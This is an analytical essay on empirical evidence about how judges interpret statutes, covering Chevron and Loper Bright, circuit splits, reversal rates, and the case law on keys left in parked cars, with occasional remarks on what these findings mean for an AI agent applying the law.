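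They classified readings by whom they favoured, counting those that helped employers, prosecutors or accused polluters as conservative and those that helped employees, immigrants or civil rights plaintiffs as liberal. Instead of party of appointment, they gave each judge an ideology score from −1 to +1, based on the politics of the appointing president and of the senators from the judge's home state. A panel's score is the average for the judges in the majority. They then estimated how often panels at each point on the scale would accept a reading, holding other features of the case constant.

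| Agency's reading | Rule the court applied | Most liberal panels accept | Most conservative panels accept | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Weaker or no deference | 81% | 18% | 63 |
| Liberal | *Chevron* | 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Conservative | Weaker or no deference | 24% | 60% | 36 |
| Conservative | *Chevron* | 51% | 74% | 23 |

On these estimates, *Chevron* made panels much more likely to accept readings they presumably disliked. The most conservative panels accepted 18% of liberal readings without it and 66% with it.

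The table compares the most liberal panels in the data with the most conservative, and few litigants face either. The gaps between less extreme panels are smaller. The published coefficients imply that panels with scores of −0.3 and +0.3 would differ in how often they adopt liberal readings by about 40 percentage points without *Chevron* and about 14 with it.

The statistical evidence that the gap narrowed is also weaker than the percentages suggest. The regression includes a term for whether ideology matters less under *Chevron*. Its sign is consistent with that effect for both liberal and conservative readings, but it isn't statistically significant for either. Barnett and colleagues reply that such a term is misleading on its own in this kind of model, and they rely on plots of the estimated percentages. The plots are good evidence that agencies did better under *Chevron* before most kinds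 of panel, but they are less conclusive about the gap because they give no margin of error for how much it shrank. The estimate of 18% also comes from one end of a curve fitted to only about 130 liberal readings that courts reviewed without *Chevron*.

Another difficulty is that judges chose when to apply *Chevron*. In *Deference Realities* (2026), Stiglitz criticises earlier studies for selecting cases by whether the court cited *Chevron*. Suppose a liberal panel would accept 45 out of 100 conservative readings with or without *Chevron*. It cites *Chevron* in all 45 of those cases, but in only 25 of the 55 where it rejects the agency's reading. A researcher would find that the panel accepted 64% of readings when it cited *Chevron* and none when it didn't, and might conclude that *Chevron* had a large effect, even though it changed none of the panel's decisions.

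Panels do seem to have cited *Chevron* selectively when the agency's reading was conservative. Barnett and colleagues found that the most liberal panels were up to 16 points less likely than the most conservative panels to apply it to those readings. They found no such pattern for liberal readings, where the gap fell from 63 points to 25. If selective citation explained that fall, conservative panels should have avoided *Chevron* more often for liberal readings, because they rejected more of them. *Chevron* therefore plausibly narrowed the gap, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

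Much of the political influence that remained under *Chevron* seems to have come from judges' decisions about whether the statute was ambiguous. The agency won 94% of the time when judges called the statute ambiguous, but only 39% when they called it clear. When the agency's reading was liberal, the most conservative panels called the statute clear 40% of the time and the most liberal panels 19%. When the reading was conservative, the figures were 27% and 41%. These differences are significant only at the 10% level, but they suggest a problem with having an AI agent defer to officials whenever a statute is unclear. The agent would still have to decide which statutes are unclear, and judges' decisions about that seem to depend partly on whether they like the official's reading.

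Individual judges varied more than their party labels suggest. Stephen Reinhardt, a liberal judge on the Ninth Circuit, accepted every liberal reading he reviewed and 22% of the conservative ones. But about a third of the 30 liberal judges who cast the most votes treated the two kinds of reading almost equally, and ten of the 30 conservative judges who cast the most votes clearly favoured liberal readings. Some of this variation is noise, since a judge needed only 20 votes to be listed.

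Barnett and colleagues found no whistleblower effect. Mixed panels were no more likely than one-party panels to accept readings that their ideology would lead them to reject, and the small differences ran opposite to Cross and Tiller's prediction. The courts may have changed since the early 1990s, or the D.C. Circuit may have been unusual.

Part of the conflict may also come from how they measured ideology. A unanimous mixed panel's score includes the judge from the other party, which pulls the score towards the middle. If she moderates her colleagues, the analysis can attribute that effect to the panel's moderate score instead of to her presence as a whistleblower. Their result therefore counts against the idea that a lone partisan has special power to enforce the rules, but it is weaker evidence against the simpler idea that mixed panels reach more moderate results.

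### What the gaps imply about error

If every case has one right answer, the average error rate of two groups of judges is at least half the gap between their acceptance rates. For the average Democratic and Republican appointees in Miles and Sunstein, that minimum is about 7% for liberal readings and 9% for conservative ones. The true error rates could be much higher. On liberal readings, for instance, acceptance rates of 74% and 60% would allow a Democratic and a Republican appointee to disagree in anywhere from 14% to 67% of cases.

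The minimum error rates are much higher for the most ideologically extreme panels in Barnett and colleagues' study. When reviewing liberal agency interpretations, the most liberal and most conservative panels must have had an average error rate of at least 31.5% without *Chevron* and 12.5% with it. For conservative interpretations, the minimums are 18% and 11.5%. These figures assume that both groups of panels reviewed comparable cases. Barnett and colleagues controlled for circuit and subject, but they acknowledge that courts don't assign cases entirely at random.

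The acceptance rates also put upper and lower bounds on how often the extreme panels would disagree. On liberal readings, they would disagree in 63% to 99% of cases without *Chevron* and in 25% to 43% with it. These ranges don't overlap, so if the estimates are right, the panels disagreed less under *Chevron*, regardless of which readings each panel accepted. On conservative readings, the ranges are 36% to 84% and 23% to 75%, which overlap, so the rates alone don't establish whether disagreement fell.

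Less disagreement under *Chevron* doesn't mean judges understood statutes better, because they had an easier question to answer. Without deference, a judge reviewing the label rule has to decide whether the statute protects drivers. Under *Chevron* she could think the statute was a tax measure and still uphold the agency's view that it was a safety measure, if that view was reasonable. Two judges could therefore agree on the result while disagreeing about what the statute was for. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger interprets the findings of Barnett and colleagues as evidence that *Chevron* biased judges towards the government. If the agency was wrong, judges who deferred to it all upheld the same mistaken reading, and this would look like an improvement in a study of disagreement.

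The minimums can't serve as a target for an AI agent either. An agent that misread 15% of the statutes in these cases might be better or worse than the average appeals judge, because the voting data are consistent with a judge's error rate of either 10% or 40%.

### When agencies err in one direction

A judge may accept far more liberal readings than conservative ones without being biased. Agencies might stretch statutes more often when they pursue conservative policies, perhaps because Congress wrote many regulatory statutes to protect workers or the environment. In that case, a perfectly accurate judge would reject more conservative readings, and her record would look partisan. Reinhardt's defenders could say this about his votes, and nobody could refute them from his record alone.

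This objection is weaker when two groups are compared. If conservative readings were worse on average, accurate judges from both parties would reject more of them. But in Miles and Sunstein's data, Democratic appointees were 23 percentage points more likely to uphold a liberal reading than a conservative one, while Republican appointees were 10 points less likely. One-sided errors by agencies can't explain both results if the two groups reviewed comparable cases.

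Differences in the quality of the agencies' readings could still explain one group's votes. Conservative readings may have been bad enough to justify the 23-point gap in the Democratic appointees' votes, in which case the Republican appointees made all the mistakes. Or liberal readings may have been somewhat worse, and the Republican appointees were right. Democratic appointees seem to respond more to whether a reading is liberal or conservative, but the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant. Even a perfectly symmetrical pattern wouldn't show that both groups were equally at fault, because the correct voting record might not lie halfway between theirs.

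In the sample of Barnett and colleagues, courts accepted 74% of agencies' liberal readings and 69% of their conservative ones. This is weak evidence that agencies did not err much more in one direction, because the rates depend on the judges whose accuracy is in question and on which disputes people chose to take to court.

### Agencies in court since *Loper Bright*

Six years before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, Barnett and colleagues warned that ending it could increase the role of partisanship. Their estimates for cases decided without *Chevron* are the most obvious basis for predicting how judges will vote now that it is gone. But judges in those cases had chosen or been required to use another rule, so the cases may differ from those that *Chevron* would once have governed.

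The first evidence since the decision is about how often agencies win. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, examined federal decisions that cited the case in its first six months, from June to December 2024. Courts fully upheld a new agency rule in only six of 37 direct challenges and blocked, suspended or sent back the rule in the other 31, or 84%. But they upheld 71% of agency orders, such as permits and enforcement decisions. Overall, the government won 62.8% of civil cases.

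The 84% figure doesn't mean that *Loper Bright* led courts to strike down 84% of new rules. Craig thinks many of those rules would have been vulnerable anyway. Each ruling counts separately, even when several courts ruled on the same rule, as they did with a Department of Education rule that extended a ban on sex discrimination in schools to gender identity. Many of the orders were temporary. Challengers can also often choose which district court to sue in, and presumably choose one where they expect to win.

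The government succeeded in 62.8% of the civil cases in Craig's data. In the sample of Barnett and colleagues, courts accepted about 71% of all agency readings, but that sample covers only published appeal decisions about what statutes mean. Craig's data also include district court decisions and disputes over other matters, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of ending *Chevron*.

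Stiglitz gives a reason to doubt that deference rules have much effect on how often agencies win. He trained language models on cases that law students had labelled, then used them to search about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals, going back to 1875. The models identified about 28,000 decisions that reviewed an agency's reading of a statute and classified who won each one. Stiglitz then compared periods in which courts were supposed to give agencies different amounts of deference. He found no consistent link between the rule in force and how often agencies won, and the arrival of *Chevron* made no substantial difference.

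One possible reason is that agencies adapt. Stiglitz models an agency that chooses how bold a reading to adopt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and judges who each tolerate readings up to some level of boldness. Suppose that the judges' limits are evenly spread over the scale. An agency that chooses boldness *x* wins with probability 1 − *x*. If it values a victory at *x* and a defeat at nothing, its expected gain is

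*x*(1 − *x*),

which is greatest when *x* = 0.5. The agency therefore wins half its cases.

Now suppose a deference rule makes every judge tolerate an extra 0.2. If the agency didn't react, it would win 70% of the time. But its expected gain is now *x*(1.2 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* = 0.6, so it adopts a bolder reading and wins only 60% of the time. The agency's reaction cancels half of the rule's effect on the win rate, even though the rule changed how every judge decides.

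Even in this model, deference should raise agencies' win rates somewhat, but Stiglitz found no consistent rise. He suggests that courts lack the time to examine most agency readings from scratch, so they tend to defer under any rule. He thinks the rules are flexible enough that judges who care about a case can reach the result they want.

His finding is consistent with the claim that *Chevron* narrowed the party gap. A win rate is an average over all judges, so it can stay the same while liberal and conservative judges move closer together or further apart. But if Stiglitz is right that judges can get around any deference rule in the cases they care about, *Chevron* would have had the least effect on the most political cases.

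Neither Craig's figures nor Stiglitz's comparison of periods measures the party gap since 2024, so they can't show whether the warning by Barnett and colleagues has come true. Craig sorts decisions by the kind of agency action, not by the judges who made them. A proper test would have to sort both judges and readings by political direction, as the earlier studies did. It would also need cases from more than one administration. All of Craig's cases come from the last months of a Democratic presidency, whose new rules probably included too few conservative readings for such a comparison.

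### Purpose as one part of a vote

A vote to accept or reject an agency's reading shows what a judge concluded about the statute's meaning, but not what she thought the statute was for. Her vote may not match her view of the purpose even when the question is whom the statute protects. Craig describes several lawsuits over a federal law against unwanted telephone sales calls. The law protects a "residential telephone subscriber", and the defendants argued that this did not include cell phone users. The Federal Communications Commission had treated them as covered since 2003. After *Loper Bright*, courts in New York, California and Ohio each had to consider the question without *Chevron* deference.

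All three courts sided with the cell phone users, but for different reasons. The New York court noted how long people had relied on the agency's position, then decided that "residential" describes the subscriber, not the type of telephone. The California court discussed Congress's aim of protecting people from such calls and found that Congress had given the agency authority to fill in the details. The Ohio court found the agency's view persuasive. A study of votes would record three identical results, although only some of the courts explicitly reasoned from the law's purpose.

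The party gap also doesn't isolate disagreement about purpose. When Democratic and Republican appointees differ by 14 or 19 points in their votes on an agency's reading, some may disagree about the statute's purpose, while others may agree about the purpose but disagree about grammar, precedent, how far to trust the agency or whether the statute is ambiguous. The gap in judgments about purpose alone could be smaller than the gap in votes, or larger if judges who disagree about purpose often reach the same result on other grounds.

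## Conflicts between courts reading the same or similar statutes

Conflicts between courts can reveal more about purpose than judges' votes on agencies' readings of statutes do. Two courts that answer the same question differently usually publish their reasons, so a reader can often tell whether they disagreed about what the statute was for or about something else.

### How a circuit split arises

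The Newspaper Preservation Act exempts some agreements between struggling rival newspapers from antitrust law, provided the Attorney General consents in writing. The Justice Department took the position that newspapers needed this consent to get the exemption, but not to make the agreement. The D.C. Circuit upheld that position in 1976, as did the Sixth Circuit in 1991. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected it and held that the statute's plain words make an agreement without consent unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2026, so an agreement made without consent that is valid in Ohio may be unenforceable in Nevada.

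The Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) includes this example and explains that such conflicts last because the first published panel decision on a question generally binds every later panel in its circuit.

Two judges on a three-judge panel can settle a statute's meaning for a whole circuit for decades, even if most of their colleagues would have read it differently. A circuit split shows that the first panels to reach the question disagreed, but not how the other judges in either circuit would have voted.

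### How many splits there are and how long they last

Nobody keeps a complete list of these conflicts. The Congressional Research Service reviewed every published federal appeals decision from 2025 and listed 97 in which the court acknowledged a split on an issue it had to decide. All 97 splits were still unresolved in July 2026. The largest group, 28 decisions, concerned criminal law and procedure, while immigration and civil procedure had nine each.

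The number depends on how the list was compiled. The list covers only topics likely to interest Congress, and it omits cases in which only a dissenting judge saw a conflict or a court departed from another circuit without saying so. But it may also include conflicts that a careful reader would attribute to different facts. Because it counts decisions, a dispute that two courts joined in the same year could appear twice. Some entries also concern the Constitution rather than a statute.

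SoCal Appellate (2024), a legal blog, cited a much higher estimate of about 400 new splits a year. It attributed the figure to an unnamed study, so the estimate is hard to check.

The best data on what happens to splits come from Beim and Rader's *Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (2019). They started from a law journal's summaries of new splits and traced every circuit and case involved in each one. Their data cover 136 splits that began between 2005 and 2013. The Supreme Court resolved 43, about a third, and left the other 93 in place.

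When the Court resolved a split, it did so within three years. After that, waiting longer didn't make a resolution more likely. The unresolved splits still mattered because people kept bringing cases about the same questions. An AI agent that encounters an old split therefore can't assume that the Court will resolve it.

Some judges and scholars defend splits because they think courts learn from one another's attempts, so the law improves while the Supreme Court waits. *Twelve sisters*, a dissertation on regional independence in the federal courts, tested this idea on 151 active splits in search and seizure, employment discrimination, securities and labor law, and found little evidence of learning. Several circuits may therefore consider a question for twenty years without getting closer to a correct answer.

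The Supreme Court now has less capacity to resolve splits than when Beim and Rader collected their data. It heard 73 cases in its 2024-25 term and 59 in the next, according to Bomboy's *The Supreme Court in Review* (2026). *Which Splits?*, in the *California Law Review*, estimates that about half of the Court's cases involve conflicts between lower courts, while the Congressional Research Service reports that commentators often put the share at around 70%. At those rates, a 59-case term would resolve about 30 to 41 conflicts. Lawyers also see declining interest in resolving splits, according to Law360's *5 Circuit Splits To Watch At The High Court* (September 2026).

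The share of splits that the Court resolves may therefore have fallen below a third. The list of 97 can't show whether it has, because its compilers removed decisions that the Supreme Court or the circuits themselves had already overturned. Congress could resolve any split about a statute by amending the statute, but seldom does. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found only 65 instances between 1990 and 1998 of Congress passing a law to overrule or confirm an appeals court's decision.

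The splits that the Supreme Court resolves are also more politically polarised than the rest. Political scientists later analysed 119 of the splits in Beim and Rader's data, comparing how Democratic and Republican appointees voted when their circuit first faced the question. In the median split, the two groups' support for a given answer differed by 19 percentage points. The Court resolved 58% of the most polarised tenth of splits and 17% of the least polarised tenth. Someone who followed only the Supreme Court would therefore overestimate how often politics divides judges over statutes.

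### The missing denominator

Whether 97 splits is a lot depends on how many questions the courts answered. The twelve regional courts of appeals published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year, so 97 splits are equivalent to about 3% of that total. If the estimate of 400 is right, the figure is about 12%. The same courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits, according to tables from U.S. Courts, and left 86% of those decisions unpublished. The 97 splits are equivalent to 0.4% of all the decisions on the merits.

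None of these percentages measures how often courts disagree about statutes. Many opinions apply a precedent that already binds the panel, or decide whether the evidence supported a verdict, and a court can't start a split in those cases. The right denominator is the number of statutory questions that at least two circuits answered when each was free to choose. No one seems to have counted these questions, probably because agreement attracts little attention. When a fourth circuit follows three others, journals don't report it, and litigants can't cite it as a conflict for the Supreme Court to resolve.

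Even with the right denominator, the share of questions that produce a split would overstate disagreement between any two courts. A question counts as split whether the circuits divide six to six or eleven to one. Suppose that every circuit usually reads a statute in the same way, but each has an independent 5% chance of departing from the usual reading. If *n* circuits consider the question, the chance of a split is

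1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> − 0.05<sup>*n*</sup>.

With two circuits, the chance of a split is 9.5%. With five, which is about the average number in Beim and Rader's splits, it is 23%, and with all twelve regional circuits it is 46%. The chance rises because there are more courts that could differ, even though each court is equally dependable throughout.

Real circuits aren't independent, since later courts read what earlier ones wrote. That probably makes splits rarer than the formula implies, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. The cases that reach a court of appeals are harder than most legal questions, because parties tend to settle or drop the easy ones, so the rate of circuit splits wouldn't measure how often a statute is unclear to the people who have to follow it.

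### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The Supreme Court overturns most of the decisions it reviews. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* counts 938 reversals in 1,313 cases since 2007, or 71.4%. In the 2024-25 term, the Court reversed 47 decisions and affirmed 16. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) reports reversal rates of 77% for the Fifth Circuit (ten of thirteen cases) and 100% for the First, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits.

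These reversal rates, though above 50%, don't measure how often the appeals courts err, because the Supreme Court justices choose their cases. Four of the nine must vote to accept a case, and a justice who thinks the lower court was right has less reason to do so when the Court hears so few. The appeals courts must hear every proper appeal from a district court's final decision, and they reverse much less often. The First Circuit reversed 14.4% of the time in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts, but that figure covers sentencing, evidence and procedure as well as the meaning of statutes.

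Dividing reversals by all the appeals the courts decided is no better, because it treats every decision that the Supreme Court didn't review as correct. The Court reversed the twelve regional circuits 42 times in the 2024-25 term, equal to about 0.2% of the number of appeals they decide on the merits in a year. The apparent error rate is therefore either three-quarters or about 0.2%, depending on the denominator.

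Hansford points out in *Measuring the Effects of Specialization with Circuit Split Resolutions* that splits distort reversal rates in another way. Several circuits may have taken the position that the Supreme Court rejects, but the Court reverses only the one whose case it heard. Suppose four circuits read the label rule for solvent drums as a tax measure, two read it as a safety measure, and the Supreme Court decides that it is a safety measure. If the Court took its case from one of the four, the statistics show a reversal for that circuit but not for the other three. If it took its case from one of the two, they show no reversals, although four circuits had the law wrong in the Court's view.

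Hansford proposes instead judging circuits by how they fare when the Supreme Court resolves splits. This uses the evidence better, but it still measures agreement with the Court rather than accuracy. If the justices misread the label rule, this method credits the two circuits that made the same mistake.

There is some reason to doubt that the Supreme Court's answers track what most circuits think. Summers and Newman (2011), in *Toward A Better Understanding of USSC Decisions*, found that the Court seemed uninfluenced by the majority view when it resolved splits. That would be surprising if every question had one right answer and circuits found it independently. Suppose each circuit is right 70% of the time and neither answer starts out more likely. When four circuits oppose two, the odds that the four are right are

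(0.7/0.3)<sup>4−2</sup> ≈ 5.4 to 1,

or about 84%. An accurate Supreme Court should then side with the larger group in most such cases. If it doesn't, perhaps the four circuits copied one another, or the questions are so hard that each circuit does little better than chance, or the justices are the ones making the mistakes. The evidence is mixed, however. Stefanie Lindquist and David Klein found in 2006 that the balance of circuits on each side did help to predict which answer the Court would choose.

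Reversal rates also change when the justices do. Fitzpatrick (2025), in *Is the 5th Circuit too extreme for the Supreme Court yet?*, notes that the Fifth Circuit was the least reversed circuit from 1995 to 2015. Whether it did unusually badly in 2024-25 depends on the measure. It came in the middle on unanimous reversals, the measure he gives most weight. Law360's *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* reported in July 2026 that the justices had found fault with circuit judges less often that term. Lawyers said this was probably because circuit judges were becoming better attuned to the Court's conservative majority. Judges who improve their record this way have become better at predicting the Supreme Court, but not necessarily at reading statutes. The same would be true of an AI system trained to avoid reversal.

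### Keys left in parked cars

Splits and reversals cover every kind of legal disagreement, and few of them concern whom a statute protects. A group of older state and local cases addresses that question much more directly. Many American legislatures and cities made it an offence to leave a parked car unlocked or with the key in it. Thieves took cars whose drivers had broken these rules and then ran into people, who sued the owners. Courts had to ask, as in section 14 of the *Restatement*, whether the rule protects people on the road from a thief's bad driving or protects other people from other harms.

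In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley in Washington with the key in the switch. Within two hours, a stranger drove it away and ran over Ross. The D.C. Circuit held the truck's owner responsible. It reasoned that an unlocked car is not much more likely to be stolen than an unlocked bicycle, but is far more likely to injure someone if a child or a thief meddles with it. The court therefore concluded that the rule against leaving vehicles unlocked was meant "to promote the safety of the public in the streets", not to spare owners and the police the trouble of thefts. It overruled its own 1916 decision.

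In *Ney v. Yellow Cab* (1954), a Chicago taxi driver left his cab unattended without stopping the engine or removing the key, and a thief stole it and crashed into Ney's vehicle while fleeing. The Illinois Supreme Court similarly treated the statute as a safety measure for the public's benefit, but it gave the breach less weight than the D.C. Circuit had. It held that the breach was evidence of negligence, and that a jury could still decide the driver's carelessness hadn't caused the crash.

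In the same year, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by a motorcyclist whom a car thief had hit in San Francisco. The rule that the car's owner had broken in *Richards v. Stanley* looks much like the one in *Ney*, except for its last part:

| Case | What the rule required of a driver leaving a vehicle | What it added | Result for the injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross v. Hartman*, Washington, D.C. | Lock the lever, throttle or switch that sets the vehicle in motion | Nothing on civil claims | Owner liable |
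| *Ney v. Yellow Cab*, Illinois | Stop the engine, lock the ignition, remove the key | On a slope, set the brake and turn the front wheels to the curb | Owner can be liable |
| *Richards v. Stanley*, San Francisco | Stop the engine, lock the ignition, remove the key | A breach must not affect a claim for the theft or the insurance, or have any other bearing on a civil case | Owner not liable |

California's decision therefore doesn't show that its judges disagreed with Illinois's about purpose. The city had expressly kept breaches of its rule out of civil cases, so the ordinance couldn't help the motorcyclist whatever its purpose was. The court then applied ordinary negligence law and held that the owner had no duty to protect him, partly because she had no reason to expect that a thief would drive badly.

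Disagreements about causation, too, can look like disagreements about purpose. In *Galbraith v. Levin* (1948), the highest court in Massachusetts also rejected a claim against a car's owner, because the theft and the thief's driving were independent acts that, in its view, broke the link between the owner's carelessness and the injury. A judge can accept that a rule protects pedestrians and still think that the thief, not the owner, caused the harm.

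The two issues overlap. The court in *Ross* decided that the rule existed to prevent injuries by meddlers and thieves, and therefore that a thief's intervention couldn't excuse the owner. A court that sees the rule as a precaution against theft alone has no such reason to hold the owner responsible for what the thief does next. The opinions therefore need careful reading before anyone counts them as agreeing or disagreeing about purpose.

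*Meihost v. Meihost* (1966) contrasts most clearly with *Ross* and *Ney*. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court appears to have read an ignition-key ordinance as meant to deter theft, not to protect the public from a thief's driving. New York courts have read their state's version as meant both to deter theft and to prevent injuries by unauthorised drivers. The Texas court has asked whether protecting people like the victim was one of the statute's purposes. An injured pedestrian would meet that test under the New York reading, but might not if a court required a single main purpose.

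The wording of the three rules in the table gives limited help, since none of them mentions thieves or pedestrians. The Illinois rule's clause about brakes and wheels is plainly there for safety, because it stops cars from rolling into people. The legislature put the duty to remove the key in the same sentence, which supports the decision in *Ney*. But the clause could also suggest that the legislature was thinking about runaway cars. A person hit by a thief would then be in much the same position as the owner of the drowned sheep in *Gorris v Scott*. However, removing the key does little to stop a car from rolling, so that part of the rule was probably aimed at people who might drive the car away. The wording doesn't show whether the legislature cared more about the loss of the car or about what the thief might do with it.

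An AI agent that manages a delivery fleet would face the same problem if a manager told it to have drivers leave their keys in the vans to save time at each stop. If the rule against this protects the public from thieves' driving, the protective-purpose filter requires the agent to refuse. If the rule protects owners from theft, it protects the agent's own principal, who has chosen to take the risk, so the filter gives the agent no reason to refuse, although following the order would still break the law.

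There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of states on each side of the question about purpose. Surveys of this case law tend to sort decisions by whether the owner could be liable. That groups *Richards*, which was decided on an express clause, with *Galbraith*, which was decided on causation, and *Meihost*, in which purpose apparently played an important part. A useful count would have to record the wording of each rule, whether the court reached the issue of purpose, and what it decided. It would also have to account for changes over time, such as the D.C. Circuit's reversal of its own position.

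### Whether the purpose should matter at all

Judges can agree completely about a rule's purpose and still disagree about what follows from it. In *Kernan v. American Dredging* (1958), a tug was towing a scow, a flat-bottomed boat, along a river in Philadelphia. The scow carried an open-flame kerosene lamp no more than three feet above the water, though Coast Guard rules required such lights to be at least eight feet up. The lamp ignited petroleum vapour lying over the river, and a seaman on the tug died. A lamp at the required height wouldn't have ignited the vapour.

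The height rule existed to make boats visible and prevent collisions. Under the ordinary test, the claim for the seaman's death should have failed for the same reason as the claim in *Gorris*, because a fire was not the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent. The US Supreme Court allowed the claim by five votes to four.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion relied on a different statute, which lets seamen and railway workers sue their employers. The Court had already held employers liable to railway workers for breaches of certain safety laws, even when those laws were meant to prevent a different kind of injury. Brennan saw no reason to treat seamen differently, since Congress had given both groups the same generous remedy. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the four dissenters, would have kept the usual rule, which limits liability to the kind of injury a safety law was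 meant to prevent.

The nine justices agreed on why the lamp should have been higher, but disagreed about whether the compensation statute made that reason irrelevant, which is partly a disagreement about that statute's purpose. The decision applied only to claims under that federal scheme, so it didn't abolish the ordinary test. But it weakens the idea that an agent could determine whom a rule protects by studying that rule alone. A breach of the same lighting rule could make an employer liable for a seaman's burns but give a passer-by with identical burns no claim on that basis.

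### A retired firefighter and the Disabilities Act

*Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025) shows a similar division over a modern statute. Karyn Stanley became a firefighter in Florida in 1999. At the time, the city paid towards health insurance until age 65 for employees who retired because of a disability. In 2003 it cut this to 24 months for most of these retirees, but kept the longer benefit for people who retired after 25 years of service. Stanley developed Parkinson's disease, retired in 2018 and later sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act forbids employers from discriminating against a "qualified individual", which it defines as someone who can do the job that she "holds or desires".

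The question was whether the employment part of the Act protects retirees. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that it protects them only if the discrimination affected them while they held or wanted a job they could do. He relied on the present tense of "holds or desires" and argued that Congress had chosen to protect particular people, not benefits as such. In his view, the Act's broad goal of ending discrimination couldn't extend it to people the text left out.

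Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the Act was meant to stop employers from discriminating in what people earn by working, including benefits they collect after they retire. She thought the words "qualified individual" mean that employers don't have to hire people who can't do a job, and that they have no sensible role in deciding who keeps retirement benefits. She also criticised the majority's textualism, arguing that judges who refuse to consider what Congress was trying to achieve find it easier to follow their own preferences.

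Justices Gorsuch and Jackson disagree about which class of people the statute protects, which is half of the protective-purpose test. Gorsuch based his answer on the Act's verbs, while Jackson relied on its aims.

Lower courts had disagreed over the same point for about 27 years, whereas Beim and Rader's resolved splits ended within three. By 1998 the Second and Third Circuits had allowed retirees to sue, while the Eleventh Circuit had not, and the Sixth, Seventh and Ninth later joined the Eleventh. Throughout the split, a disabled retiree in New York could bring a federal claim that one in Florida could not.

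*Stanley*, *Kernan* and the key cases were selected because judges disagreed. They show that reasonable courts can disagree about whom a statute protects and whether that should matter, but not how often they do. For every dispute like Stanley's, there may be hundreds of cases in which the protected class was so obvious that neither side argued about it.

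## What judges cite and what they say they do

The two sides in *Stanley* relied on different kinds of evidence. Counting how often judges cite each kind might show how they usually decide what a statute is for, and whether they choose evidence to suit the result. Researchers have tried this, and two of them also asked judges how they read statutes. The judges' answers suggest that the evidence cited in an opinion is a poor guide to what decided the case.

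### Counting references to purpose

*An Empirical Investigation of Judicial Decisionmaking, Statutory Interpretation, and the Chevron Doctrine* (Czarnezki, 2008) covers 347 votes by appeals judges in 70 environmental cases that cited *Chevron* from 2003 to 2005. Czarnezki tried to record each time a judge invoked a statute's underlying purpose, but found the count uninformative because many opinions open by stating the statute's general purpose and never make clear how it bears on the legal question.

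Judicial opinions can differ greatly in how much they rely on statutory purpose. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court decided how far the Interior Department could restrict changes to endangered animals' habitat. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, committee reports and the Endangered Species Act's broad purpose of protecting threatened species. Scalia's dissent relied on the text alone and reached the opposite conclusion just as firmly. Because the majority gave three grounds, a reader can't tell whether purpose changed anyone's vote.

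The *2018 Supplement to Statutory Interpretation* (Popkin, 2018) describes a case in which purpose had a more visible role. A Maine law denied overtime pay for a list of activities ending with "packing for shipment or distribution". There was no comma before "or", so it was unclear whether the law exempted distribution itself or only packing. An appeals court found the wording ambiguous and ruled for a dairy's delivery drivers, because Maine courts must read ambiguous wage laws to serve their remedial purpose. A researcher counting mentions of purpose would treat this opinion and the one in *Babbitt* the same.

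Legislative history is easier to count. It consists of the records a legislature leaves while passing a law, such as committee reports, debates and earlier drafts. Czarnezki counted it only when a judge used it to support an interpretation. In 114 of the 347 votes, about a third, the judge signed an opinion that used it this way. Judges voted for the pro-environment side in 53% of those votes and 42% of the rest. A judge's ideology score did not predict whether the judge would sign such an opinion. Czarnezki took this as mild evidence that views about method affect votes separately from politics.

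The 11-point gap is weaker evidence than it appears. By Czarnezki's test, a gap this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. That test treats each vote as independent, but the 347 votes concerned only 116 questions, and judges on a panel usually vote together. If they always did, the comparison would be between about 38 rulings that used legislative history and 78 that did not, and a gap this large would appear by chance about 30% of the time. Czarnezki also points out that a conservative judge who joins a liberal colleague's opinion is counted as having used the evidence cited in it. This could hide a real link between ideology and choice of evidence.

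His data show a clearer sign of strategy in how judges decided whether a statute was ambiguous. Judges in the most liberal third of the ideology scale called the statute clear in 36% of their votes, compared with 26% for those in the most conservative third. When the liberal judges called a statute clear, 69% of their votes were pro-environment, compared with 44% when they called it ambiguous. Judges in the middle of the scale showed no such difference. The agencies were part of a Republican administration at the time, so a liberal judge who disliked an agency's reading usually had to find the statute clear to reject it.

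### Whether the evidence persuaded the judge

A judge may cite a committee report because it persuaded her, or because it supports a result she had already chosen. Suppose Judges Clay and Dunn both sympathise with workers, and each decides the same 100 wage disputes. The committee reports favour the worker in 60 cases and the employer in 40. Clay follows the reports and cites them every time. Dunn always rules for the worker and cites a report only when it favours the worker.

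Both judges cite only sources that support the result, so a reader can't tell from a single opinion which kind of judge wrote it. The two are easier to tell apart over many cases, because workers win 60% of the cases in which Clay cites a report and 100% of those in which Dunn does.

In *Liberal Justices' Reliance on Legislative History*, Brudney and Ditslear (2008) looked for judges like Dunn among liberal Supreme Court justices. If judges use legislative history to promote their own policies, these justices should do it when they interpret labour and civil rights laws that favour employees. Brudney and Ditslear analysed all of the more than 320 majority opinions that eight liberal justices wrote on workplace law, and conclude that the opinions provide a strong case against the common view that judges use legislative history opportunistically.

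That conclusion may not extend to other fields. Brudney and Ditslear compared workplace and tax cases from 1969 to 2008 and found that the justices relied on legislative history for importantly different reasons in the two areas. In workplace cases they regularly used it to work out what bargain Congress had struck, which is close to searching for a protective purpose. In a tax case, a citation to a committee report may have little to do with whom the statute protects.

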